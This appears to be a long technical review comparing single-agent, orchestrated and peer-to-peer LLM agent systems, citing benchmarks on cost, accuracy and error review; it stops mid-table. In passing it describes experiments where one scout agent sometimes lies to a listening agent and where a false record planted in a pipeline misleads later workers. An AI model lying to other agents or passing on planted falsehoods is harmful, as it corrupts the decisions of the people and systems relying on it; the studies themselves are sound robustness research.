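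Cognition has since built several systems of the kind Yan warned against, but has been selective about which jobs it splits. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) introduced a coordinator that gives each piece of a job to a separate copy of Cognition's coding agent, on its own virtual machine, then resolves conflicts and combines the results. The coordinator can message a copy mid-task and read its full record, so it does not have to rely on a summary. Cognition suggests jobs that require few joint decisions, such as testing each page of an application or auditing each software package. To replace one icon library with another, the coordinator settles the main choices in a reusable instruction before it divides the work.

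In April, Cognition (2026) publicized a post in which Yan repeated that parallel agents make implicit choices about style and edge cases. Yan also endorsed the narrower class of systems described earlier, in which several agents advise and one writes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists the forms in use: a coding agent paired with a reviewing agent, a small model that consults a larger one on hard points, and managers that delegate. Shao (2026) reports in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* that by November the company was selling agents that can oversee a software project for days or weeks. These are a vendor's accounts of its own products. Still, Cognition has kept its 2025 diagnosis while dropping the blanket advice, which suggests that the risk depends on how many unstated choices the pieces of work have in common.

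### Groups that talk and still get it wrong

Agents can lose information even when they have a way to share it, so discussion isn't always enough to fix the problem. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile", a type of task psychologists have long used to study human groups. For example, four agents might have to choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three facts in A's favor, and each also knows one fact in B's favor that the others don't. Each agent therefore sees three facts for A and one for B, although the group as a whole has three for A and four for B.

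Anthropic gave groups of four agents hiring, investment and property-buying problems built on this principle. The agents discussed the evidence and then voted, and a group succeeded if a majority chose the option that the combined facts favored. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85 percent of the time, while groups of other Claude models succeeded 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 percent of the time.

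For most of the models, the group picked the better option less than half the time, which is worse than chance. This is possible because the facts that everyone shares favor the worse option. The high solo score shows that the choices were not too hard. Anthropic compares the result to research on people, in which members of a group either never mention what only they know or fail to press it once a consensus has formed.

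Peers therefore need more than an open channel. A designer could have each agent list all its facts before any of them states a preference, though the agents would then have more to read. That wouldn't help an agent that hears the decisive fact but still sides with the majority. Training agents to defer to a lone dissenter might help, but it would make them easier to mislead. In a related experiment, a listening agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Mythos 5 was comparatively good at both tasks, so a better model may reduce the tradeoff between trusting other agents and doubting them. The 85 percent in the hidden-profile test also doesn't show how well peers do in ordinary work, where the facts all agents have usually support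 the right answer.

The experiment does not show that an orchestrator would have done better, because the solo agent had every fact from the start, whereas an orchestrator would have to get them from four reports. If each subagent in the hiring example reported only its recommendation, the orchestrator would receive four votes for A. If each sent all four of the facts it knew, the orchestrator would have the same facts as the solo agent. To test an orchestrator, the experiment would need a fifth agent that starts with no facts and decides after reading the others' reports.

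*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups of agents on problems with exact answers. It divided the data for each of 30 algorithmic tasks equally among 2 to 100 agents and let them decide what to share and with whom. In the easiest tasks, such as finding a maximum, one agent only needs to collect a short result from each of the others. In tasks of medium difficulty, such as computing running totals, each agent depends mainly on its neighbors. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list scattered across all the agents, any agent may need data from any other. Every agent had to submit the complete answer.

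Of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2 percent for Qwen3-Next. DeepSeek's rate was 62 percent on the easiest tasks and 12 percent on the hardest. To separate the difficulty of coordination from that of the tasks, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. Dividing the data between two agents lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 15 to 49 percent relative to the single agent's. With 50 agents, it fell by 80 to 100 percent on the middle and hardest groups of tasks.

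Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather enough information but fail to integrate it, partly because DeepSeek scored 88 percent for partial correctness on the easiest tasks but had a success rate of only 62 percent. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because partial correctness on those tasks is the share of agents whose answers are close enough, while the benchmark requires a unanimous answer. A group in which nine agents out of ten are right scores 90 percent but still fails. An orchestrator would need to get the answer right only once. The models also date from 2025, and the Mythos 5 result suggests that newer ones would do better. The comparison with a single agent is the part of the study most likely to hold up, since both sides use the same model and problem.

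### Longer briefs, whole transcripts, fewer agents

The simplest remedy is to put more into the brief. The orchestrator could attach the customer's whole conversation, which would have preserved the remark about Canada but used some extra tokens. The detail about cents would still have been missing, because the server's agent learned it after receiving its brief. The orchestrator can catch such facts by having both subagents investigate and report their constraints before either builds anything, but this adds a round of work and a delay. Agents could also record decisions in a shared store as they make them. They would not have to guess which other agents need the information, but those agents would still have to find it.

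A designer can also reduce how much information the agents need to exchange. Anthropic advises dividing work by the context it requires rather than by the type of activity. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons behind the code. In one of the company's experiments, agents assigned separately to planning, implementation, testing and review used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

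An agent that passes on its whole transcript, as Yan's principle of full traces recommends, does not have to guess what the receiving agent will need. But if five subagents have each read 100,000 tokens, their orchestrator now has half a million to read. Two agents that work at the same time also cannot read each other's complete transcripts before making their choices. The app's agent could wait for the server's agent to finish and then read everything, but the work would no longer run in parallel. In a session written up as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan instead discussed single agents with carefully managed context, which can often do better than a group.

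Neubig had made a similar case in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, when GPT-4o was a leading model. Neubig, who works on the open-source coding agent OpenHands, described a system in which five specialist agents repair software. One locates the fault and passes on a summary, which often omits context that the later agents could use. Another checks the repair but lacks the tools to search for the fault itself. Neubig proposed giving one agent all the tools and combining the specialists' instructions into a single prompt. This makes the prompt longer and more expensive, and the extra material can distract the model. Neubig made an exception for agents that hold privileged information or act for different people.

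Anthropic's customers have since tried this kind of consolidation. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to consider merging routers, planners and specialist subagents into one main agent, which loads "skills" (packages of instructions for particular kinds of work) as needed. In comparisons across several enterprise deployments, this design frequently produced better results than either a group of subagents or one agent with an enormous prompt, often with less cost and delay. One company used a dozen specialist agents for customer service and struggled to keep their tone consistent, because their implicit decisions conflicted much like those about the bird and the background.

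Anthropic thinks many of these systems have so many agents because each team in the company built its own. This is an example of Conway's law, which holds that a system's design comes to resemble the communication structure of the organization that built it. In those cases, the boundaries between agents follow departments rather than the information the work requires. Anthropic would still use subagents when one agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills, when several tasks need to run in parallel with disposable contexts, or when one agent confuses its tools or has conflicting instructions. The evidence comes from enterprise products and may not apply to a software project that runs for a week.

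The developers of OpenHands now give different advice for long projects. In a 2026 post, they recommend trying CAID, their method for coordinating several agents, before giving a larger budget to a single agent that has stalled on a long task. Neubig is one of the two researchers who wrote the CAID paper. The two positions are compatible if handoffs are the bigger problem on short tasks and an overfull context is the bigger problem on long ones.

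### What isolation protects

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that when a single agent works through a long coding session, every file, tangent and half-finished thought stays in its context, which slows the agent down and raises its cost. Irrelevant material can also make its answers worse. Cognition gives the same reason for using managed copies, each of which starts with a "clean slate". On this view, handing work to another agent is useful because much of the accumulated context is left behind.

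*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of a clean context separately from that of having several agents. In long runs that built whole programs from a specification, some single agents continued one conversation, while others periodically started a new session with an empty context. The agents that started afresh made faster early progress in every comparison. By contrast, parallel subagents raised the hidden-test pass rate by only about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly drawn tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

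A single agent can therefore get some of the benefit of isolation. A restart probably does little damage in this setting because the program is on disk, where the new session can read it. But the restart does erase the record of why the agent wrote the code that way, and a restarted agent could switch the server from cents to dollars as easily as the orchestrator did. A single agent that summarizes its own history to save space runs a similar risk, though when it writes the summary, its context includes both halves of the job, so it can better judge what to keep.

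Anthropic recommends isolation mainly for subtasks that generate more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main job, and that have clear criteria for what to extract. Supplying the criteria is harder than checking the size. "Which units does the billing program use for prices?" is an ideal question for a subagent, which can read thousands of lines and answer in one word. But somebody has to know that the billing program reads the same data before anyone can ask that question.

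## Costs and results when architectures do the same work

A subagent that reports back in one word adds almost no communication overhead. Most reports are longer, and the number of reports a system needs depends on which agents exchange messages.

### Counting messages

Suppose every agent has to hear about the others' progress in each round of work. With an orchestrator, each of n subagents sends one report and receives one reply, for a total of 2n messages. In a full peer-to-peer network, each of n agents writes to the n − 1 others, for a total of n(n − 1) messages.

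| Agents doing the work | With an orchestrator | Full peer-to-peer network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 50 | 100 | 2,450 |

With three peers, or an orchestrator and three subagents, both arrangements need six messages per round. The gap grows quickly as agents are added, because the orchestrator merges the reports and each subagent reads one reply instead of a message from every other agent. If every message has 500 tokens, 50 peers together read about 1.2 million tokens per round, while an orchestrator and its 50 subagents read 50,000. But the orchestrator may drop a needed fact when it merges the reports, so subagents may miss information that peers would receive.

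The saving also comes with delays if the orchestrator handles reports one after another while the subagents wait. If each report takes 10 seconds to read and answer, the last of 4 subagents waits 40 seconds and the last of 50 waits more than eight minutes. The delay hardly matters when subagents work for hours between reports, but it can outweigh the saving when they report every minute. Peers take about as long if each agent has to read 49 messages at the same speed, but they are faster when each agent depends on only a few others. If 50 agents each exchange messages with two neighbors, they send 100 messages, no more than with an orchestrator, and each agent spends only 20 seconds on the two it receives.

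*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a multi-agent system to a corporate hierarchy. The tokens its agents use to share information and resolve conflicts are its transaction costs, the economists' term for the cost of arranging work rather than doing it. A firm can justify these costs if it gains more from dividing the work than it spends on coordination. Whether the same is true of AI agents depends heavily on the task.

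### Results on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested the five arrangements described earlier on six benchmarks, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. Every arrangement used the same tools and task prompts, and the multi-agent systems had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the design called for one. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the percentage change from that rate under each alternative. In finance, for example, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent.

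| Tasks | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Terminal tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |

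The type of task mattered far more than the choice between an orchestrator and peers. The orchestrator did better in finance and software, and the peers did better on the other four benchmarks, but the gap was never more than about five percentage points. Across all six, decentralized systems succeeded 47.7 percent of the time, single agents 46.6 percent, centralized systems 46.3 percent, hybrids 45.2 percent and independent agents 37.0 percent. The economic model of biased subagents also predicts small differences between orchestrators and peers, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the experiment did not give the agents conflicting interests.

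Records of individual runs help explain why the results for finance and planning differed so much. One planning task was to craft a wall out of diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two assignments were pointless, because the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

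In a finance task about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company filings, then followed up leads one at a time, and it covered too little. The centralized system had one agent study news and regulation, another the filings, and another the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In the running example, studying users' connections and reading the billing program are like the finance task, because neither has to wait for the other. Writing code that uses a data format is more like crafting the wall, because the format has to be chosen first.

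The finance benchmark had by far the largest gains, and the better of Kim and colleagues' explanations is that its work divides into parts that agents can do at the same time. They also suggest that coordination stops being worthwhile above about 0.40 on their scale of task complexity, but finance scores 0.407, almost the same as planning at 0.419.

### Overhead and the meaning of "matched compute"

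Coordination overhead in this study is the percentage by which a system's turns outnumber a single agent's. A turn is one step of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Average turns | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% |

Orchestrated and peer-to-peer systems have nearly the same overhead, which is consistent with their equal message counts for three agents. A curve fitted to these averages predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, but this is an extrapolation because none of the averages comes from a system with more than four agents.

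Kim and colleagues describe the arrangements as matched for compute, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. With a fixed total, more turns mean less reasoning in each. The single agent used about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid about 110. They think this is why multi-agent systems struggle when a task involves many tools. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because the statistical effect is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks, and peers did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, which had the most tools.

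The matching also seems incomplete. According to the study, all systems had the same maximum number of steps, but its appendix gives a single agent at most 10 steps and a centralized system up to 45 (three subagents, three steps each, five rounds). Centralized systems had almost the same success rate as single agents but only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra searching that a single agent with a higher limit could have done. Unequal resources don't explain the losses in planning, where the multi-agent systems had at least as many resources and still did much worse.

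A designer who can afford only a few calls to a strong model has to decide which agents should use it. In a small side experiment on web browsing, Kim and colleagues paired strong and weak models from the same company. A weak orchestrator with strong subagents beat a strong orchestrator with weak subagents for all three companies, by 2 to 5 percentage points. This suggests that the ability to find the information mattered more than the ability to manage the search. On average, though, mixed centralized teams did 12.6 points worse than teams that used only the stronger model.

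### The 45 percent ceiling

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. GPT-5 nano, a small model, solved 5 percent of the software tasks alone and 35 percent with an orchestrator and subagents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70 to 55 percent. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer errors for others to fix, while coordinating with them takes just as much work.

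The exact threshold of 45 percent is less certain. It comes from dividing one regression coefficient (0.040) by another (0.236) and converting the result to a success rate. The first coefficient, for the number of agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45 percent.

Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the coefficient they cite measures whether tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for other arrangements, as one would expect. That coefficient stays significant (p = 0.004) when they treat results from the same benchmark as related. The interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents represents the ceiling, and it is not significant by the usual standard in the same test (p = 0.105).

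Luck could also produce part of the pattern. The software and terminal results use only 20 tasks per configuration, so their margin of error is about ±20 percentage points. A lucky single-agent run raises the baseline, which tends to make any other arrangement look worse, and an unlucky run does the opposite. The researchers could separate luck from a real ceiling by measuring the baseline on one set of tasks and the gain on another.

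Even if the ceiling is real, a success rate below it doesn't guarantee that more agents will help. Single agents solved only 34.4 percent of the terminal tasks, and adding an orchestrator still made the results worse by almost a fifth. More agents can improve a low success rate only if the task has parts worth separating.

### Predicting the best architecture

The study combines its measurements in an equation that picks the best arrangement for 87 percent of configurations held out from the fitting, compared with 54 percent for a version that uses only the model's capability and 20 percent for random choice. The held-out configurations come from the same six benchmarks as the rest, however, so the equation was fitted to other models' results on those tasks. A company with a new kind of task would not have such results to fit the equation to.

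The equation predicts actual scores much less well. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simple version based on model capability, number of tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of overhead, redundancy and errors add very little. In the January 2026 post, Kim and colleagues reported an R² of 0.513 for an earlier version with 180 configurations and four benchmarks. The drop after they added two benchmarks suggests that the equation partly describes the particular tasks in the study.

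Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three models newer than those in the main study, using the web-browsing tasks. Each time, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best.

| Model | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

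All three models have the same score on the general capability index used in the study, but extra agents helped the two Gemini models much more than they helped GPT-5.2. Testing a model on the task is therefore a better way to judge whether extra agents will help than relying on its general capability. In this test, multi-agent systems were still useful for web browsing after models improved, although even these models are now about a year old.

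### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues give an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized systems, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized systems. In their January post, they described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The factor of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because single agents already fail on 53 percent of the tasks.

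In the latest version, the factor is a trace-level estimate of how much extra computation coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's records. The task-level measure, which divides a multi-agent system's failure rate by a single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates above imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for centralized systems. An orchestrator may well prevent a lot of wasted computation, but these results don't show that it makes wrong answers four times rarer.

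Designers can also learn little about success from the trace-level factor. The study gives each arrangement the same value across all six benchmarks, and the factor has no significant effect once the regression includes the other measures.

A breakdown by type of error gives more direct evidence that checking helps. Agents failed to use information established earlier at a rate of 8.3 percent in centralized systems, 11.2 percent in decentralized ones and 24.1 percent in independent ones. Contradictions followed the same order, at 9.1, 11.5 and 16.8 percent. Hybrid systems had more coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4 percent compared with 1.8 percent in centralized systems. Centralized systems still did not have a higher overall success rate than single agents, perhaps because coordination left them less capacity for the task.

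### Buying accuracy with tokens

Product developers don't usually hold compute constant. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a research system with an orchestrator and subagents scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal benchmark. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, cites this result and Cognition's warnings about scattered context as two sides of a dispute.

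Anthropic also reported that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. Multi-agent systems therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, within the range of 3 to 10 times that Anthropic gave later. The extra tokens go into copying context to several agents, exchanging messages and summarizing results. The total computation can grow so much that parallel agents take longer than a single agent. Anthropic therefore recommends parallel agents mainly for thoroughness. It also reports that some teams spent months on elaborate systems before finding that better prompts for one agent worked equally well.

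If a multi-agent system uses five times as many tokens as a single agent, it should have to outperform a single agent given the same budget. The single agent could use that budget to think for longer, or to make five attempts and submit the best. If it does as well as the multi-agent system, the benefit came from the extra tokens, and the designer can avoid the trouble of coordinating several agents.

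### One agent with the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue on theoretical grounds that a single agent should have the advantage at equal budgets. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that a group of agents produces from C. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that

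I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing C into messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. A single agent could in principle write the same messages to itself and then decide exactly as the group would.

The theorem does not settle the practical question. The inequality leaves out the tokens needed to write those messages. It also assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything in C, whereas real models overlook things in long contexts, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. It does not apply when subagents run their own searches, as the finance agents in the study by Kim and colleagues did, because the documents they find were never part of C.

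Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including debate and a chain of workers that each handle one step. The questions required several linked facts, such as finding the birthplace of a film's director and then that town's river. No agent had tools, and every design had the same limit on thinking tokens. The table shows the average accuracy across four models and two benchmarks.

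| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain of workers | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The multi-agent systems were more accurate than the single agent only at the 100-token limit, which is too low for a useful chain of reasoning in any design. At 10,000 tokens, debate and parallel roles were nearly as accurate as the single agent. The designs did not always use as many tokens as the limits allowed, or the same number as each other. In a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers at the 1,000-token limit, the chain of workers wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent and was still less accurate.

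The two designs often succeeded on different questions. In that sample of 1,175, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the chain was right on 72. The chain tended to consider more possibilities and sometimes found an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also drifted from the question more often. Running both and always recognizing the right answer would give 39 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for the single agent, but would cost more.

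Tran and Kiela tested how agents perform when they can't use their context well by damaging the text for one of the models. The chain of workers outperformed the single agent when they replaced 70 percent of the tokens with random ones. But when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent still did better. Developers often use subagents to keep irrelevant material out of the main context, and this result offers little support for doing so, at least for short questions. An agent in a long coding session has far more irrelevant material in its context than this test added.

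*PACE* (2026) pools results from many earlier studies, including the one by Tran and Kiela, and finds that multi-agent systems trail slightly on average.

| Rival to the multi-agent system | Comparisons | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One pass by a single agent | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several sampled answers | 360 | −5.1 points |
| A single agent with controlled thinking tokens or iterations | 114 | −1.2 points |

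Multi-agent systems won 37 percent of the comparisons with one pass and 24 percent with repeated sampling. One study supplies half of the comparisons in the first row, and the gap there shrinks to 1.0 point when every study counts equally. The averages also combine tasks that divide well with tasks that don't, so they are a poor guide to any particular task. They are still evidence against assuming that more agents are better by default.

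*PACE* also recommends giving any verifier to both sides of a comparison. If the app and server agents can run tests and the single agent can't, a benefit that comes from the tests will look like a benefit of dividing the labor.

### Orchestration without division of labor

Moving from one agent to an orchestrator with several subagents adds a coordinator that assigns and checks the work, and it also divides the work among agents. Santos separated the effects of these two changes in August 2026 by including a system with an orchestrator and only one worker.

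The task was to determine the value-added tax (VAT) on sales between countries. It had five steps: classify the goods, find the country whose rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the customer, rather than the supplier, must account for the tax. A program with fixed rules supplied the correct answers. The orchestrator was also ordinary code and did not call a language model. It assigned the steps in order, checked the format of each result and retried failures. Santos ran 40 invented cases five times under each arrangement.

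| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no orchestrator | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| Orchestrator, one worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Orchestrator, two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Orchestrator, three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Orchestrator, five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

The orchestrator by itself made no clear difference to accuracy or cost. Dividing the work between two workers then raised accuracy by 11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 21 points. This gain is promising but no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study. It needs a larger test, and Santos estimates that about 90 cases would be enough.

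An intermediate number of workers did best. The location of the errors suggests that dividing the work helped agents concentrate on the early steps, but dividing it too much took away context needed at the end. Of the single agent's 49 wrong runs, 30 first went wrong in choosing the country. That error disappeared with two workers, one of which handled only the first two steps. With five workers, 39 of 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the last step, where an agent had to combine four records it had not produced.

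Even five workers used only a third more tokens than the single agent, far below Anthropic's range of 3 to 10 times. The workers exchanged short, structured records, and the orchestrator used no tokens, which was possible because the steps of a VAT decision are known in advance. An orchestrator for the app and the server would need a model to work out the steps as it went.

To check whether extra tokens explained the gain, Santos gave the single agent longer instructions, worked examples and a scratchpad, which brought its token use to within 10 percent of the two-worker system's. Its accuracy rose by only one point, to 76.5 percent. The two-worker system still scored 6.5 points higher, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

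Using extra tokens to restart the task worked better. When Santos forced the first attempt in each run to time out, the system with one worker reached 88 percent, higher than any arrangement in the main test. It restarted the whole task, which in effect produced about two extra drafts filtered by the orchestrator's checks, and used 2.9 times as many tokens. This was an unplanned finding in a small study, but it fits the pooled results in *PACE*, where repeated attempts by a single agent were the hardest alternative to beat.

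Dividing the work also made the systems more vulnerable to false information. Santos replaced one correct record in each case with a correctly formatted false one. Accuracy fell by 48.5 points with two or three workers and by 31.5 points with one worker under the orchestrator. Later workers treated the false record as fact because it had passed the format checks. The single agent without an orchestrator lost only 19.5 points, but it had already finished its reasoning when the false record went in, so the comparison is unfair.

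### Job titles and the flow of work

Orchestrated and peer-to-peer systems often differ both in their roles and titles and in how they combine the agents' work. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (July 2026) separates the organization (the roles and who is accountable) from the protocol (the procedure that turns individual contributions into one answer). Its experiments used 2026 models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2.

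In one experiment, three versions of a team differed only in whether the chair, the critic or nobody was labeled "Accountable". The voting and debate protocols never use this label, so it could not affect their results. Under those protocols, the three versions' scores still differed by about 0.17 on average in a single run of ten questions, which suggests roughly how much scores can vary by chance. In another experiment, entire organizations with different roles scored up to 0.20 apart under the same protocol. The paper takes this as evidence that organization matters, but the difference is barely larger than the chance variation in the first experiment.

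The label did have an effect under a protocol in which the accountable agent writes the final answer. In all three repeats, moving the label from the chair to the critic raised scores on questions that draw on several documents. The chair used GLM-5.2 and the critic used DeepSeek, so moving the label also changed which model wrote the answer. On this evidence, calling an agent "accountable" has no effect unless the label changes what work the agent handles. The power to reject work, which Agachan and colleagues tested, differs from the label because it changes what happens next.

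None of the protocols clearly beat the best single model. On math problems, debate and a plan-then-execute protocol scored 0.90, the same as the best model alone, while voting scored 0.60. On questions about several documents, the best protocol scored 0.54 and the best single model scored 0.53. The comparison somewhat favors the single model, because the best one for each benchmark was chosen after the scores were known. Ten questions per test are too few to reliably detect a moderate advantage for either side.

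### Tests on newer models

If the ceiling found by Kim and colleagues is real, better models will gradually remove the need for several agents on any fixed set of tasks. They nevertheless concluded in their January post that smarter models would increase demand for multi-agent systems, provided the architecture suits the task. Both can be true because people give better models harder tasks.

Weak models may also not benefit from extra agents. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents on terminal tasks, using two models of different ability. Adding agents improved accuracy only when the model was good enough, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate number of agents, while cost grew roughly in proportion to the number. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 nano's jump from 5 to 35 percent on software tasks, though the tasks and designs were different.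 In every configuration, fewer than half of the solved tasks were solved consistently from run to run, so a developer who tries each architecture once could easily choose the wrong one.

*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compares single agents with multi-agent systems, both running on GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from late 2026. Each designed low-cost electricity systems for eight regions. Their plans had identical costs in five regions, but the multi-agent system's plan was slightly more expensive in the other three (New York, Mexico and South Africa).

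## When an orchestrator's review improves the work

An orchestrator can check its subagents' results and send faulty work back. Peers can criticize one another's work but have no authority to require a revision. Review improves the final product when it removes more errors than it introduces.

### Errors removed and errors introduced

Suppose five subagents each do one part of a job, and each gets its part wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five parts are right in 59 percent of jobs (0.9⁵), so 41 percent of jobs contain an error. If an orchestrator finds and repairs 70 percent of the errors, the error rate for each part falls to 3 percent, and about 14 percent of jobs (1 − 0.97⁵) contain an error.

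The orchestrator may also reject good work, and a subagent may introduce an error when it tries to revise that work. If review spoils 5 percent of the jobs that would otherwise be right, about 18 percent of all jobs end up with an error. Review stops reducing errors once it spoils about 31 percent of the jobs that would otherwise be right, because the error rate is then back at 41 percent.

In general, if n subagents each have an error rate e, and the orchestrator repairs a share c of the errors and spoils a share s of the good jobs, the share of jobs that end up right is

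(1 − s)·(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

The table keeps the same orchestrator (c = 0.7, s = 0.05) and gives it better subagents.

| Error rate per subagent | Faulty jobs without review | Faulty jobs with review | Spoiling rate at which review stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 18% | 31% |
| 5% | 23% | 12% | 17% |
| 2% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 3% |

The same review that more than halves the errors of mediocre subagents slightly worsens the work of very good ones. As its subagents improve, an orchestrator therefore has to be more careful about what it rejects.

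### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

The calculation assumes that the subagents' errors are independent and that the orchestrator is equally likely to catch any of them. Neither assumption is likely to hold if all the agents run on the same model. Shared errors among the subagents would reduce the number of faulty jobs. If all five always failed on the same jobs, only 10 percent of jobs would contain an error, though each of those would contain five errors.

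Errors that the orchestrator shares are more harmful. Suppose half of the subagents' errors come from a misconception that the orchestrator also has, and it catches 70 percent of the rest, or 35 percent of all errors. Even if it spoils nothing, 29 percent of jobs are still faulty, and review stops improving the work at a spoiling rate of 17 percent instead of 31. If the orchestrator caught all the errors it didn't share, 23 percent of jobs would still be faulty. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives a similar lower limit on errors for any family of critics with a common blind spot.

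The overlap can be large. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared models' errors on rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and errors in answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59. At 0.91, thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers. Switching to a different model helps, but it doesn't make the reviewer independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the correlation is higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer.

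*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check answers, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. It estimated how much a model's accuracy would rise if it kept trying until a verifier accepted its answer. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones. Self-checking may have helped least partly because Qwen3 models already rechecked their work in 96 percent of their answers, which left little for another check by the same model to find.

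Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. If the orchestrator repaired every error it found and introduced no new ones, about 26 percent of the five-part jobs would remain faulty with the same-model reviews and about 20 percent with the mixed pair. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so its advantage may come from that model's ability rather than from its being different from the model that produced the work. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw outputs. Still, both catch rates are well below the 70 percent used in the example, which suggests that 70 percent is optimistic for a reviewer that only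 reads the work.

### An experiment on the power to reject work

In the laptop experiment by Agachan and colleagues (September 2026), only the hierarchical team's manager could send work back. Each kind of team wrote one report on each of the 43 laptops, for 86 runs. The researchers randomly assigned models to roles from a pool of five, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the same assignment for both reports on a laptop. The same five models then scored every report from 1 to 5 on utility (recommendations, explanations of product flaws and strategic depth) and clarity (structure, coherence and conciseness).

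| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
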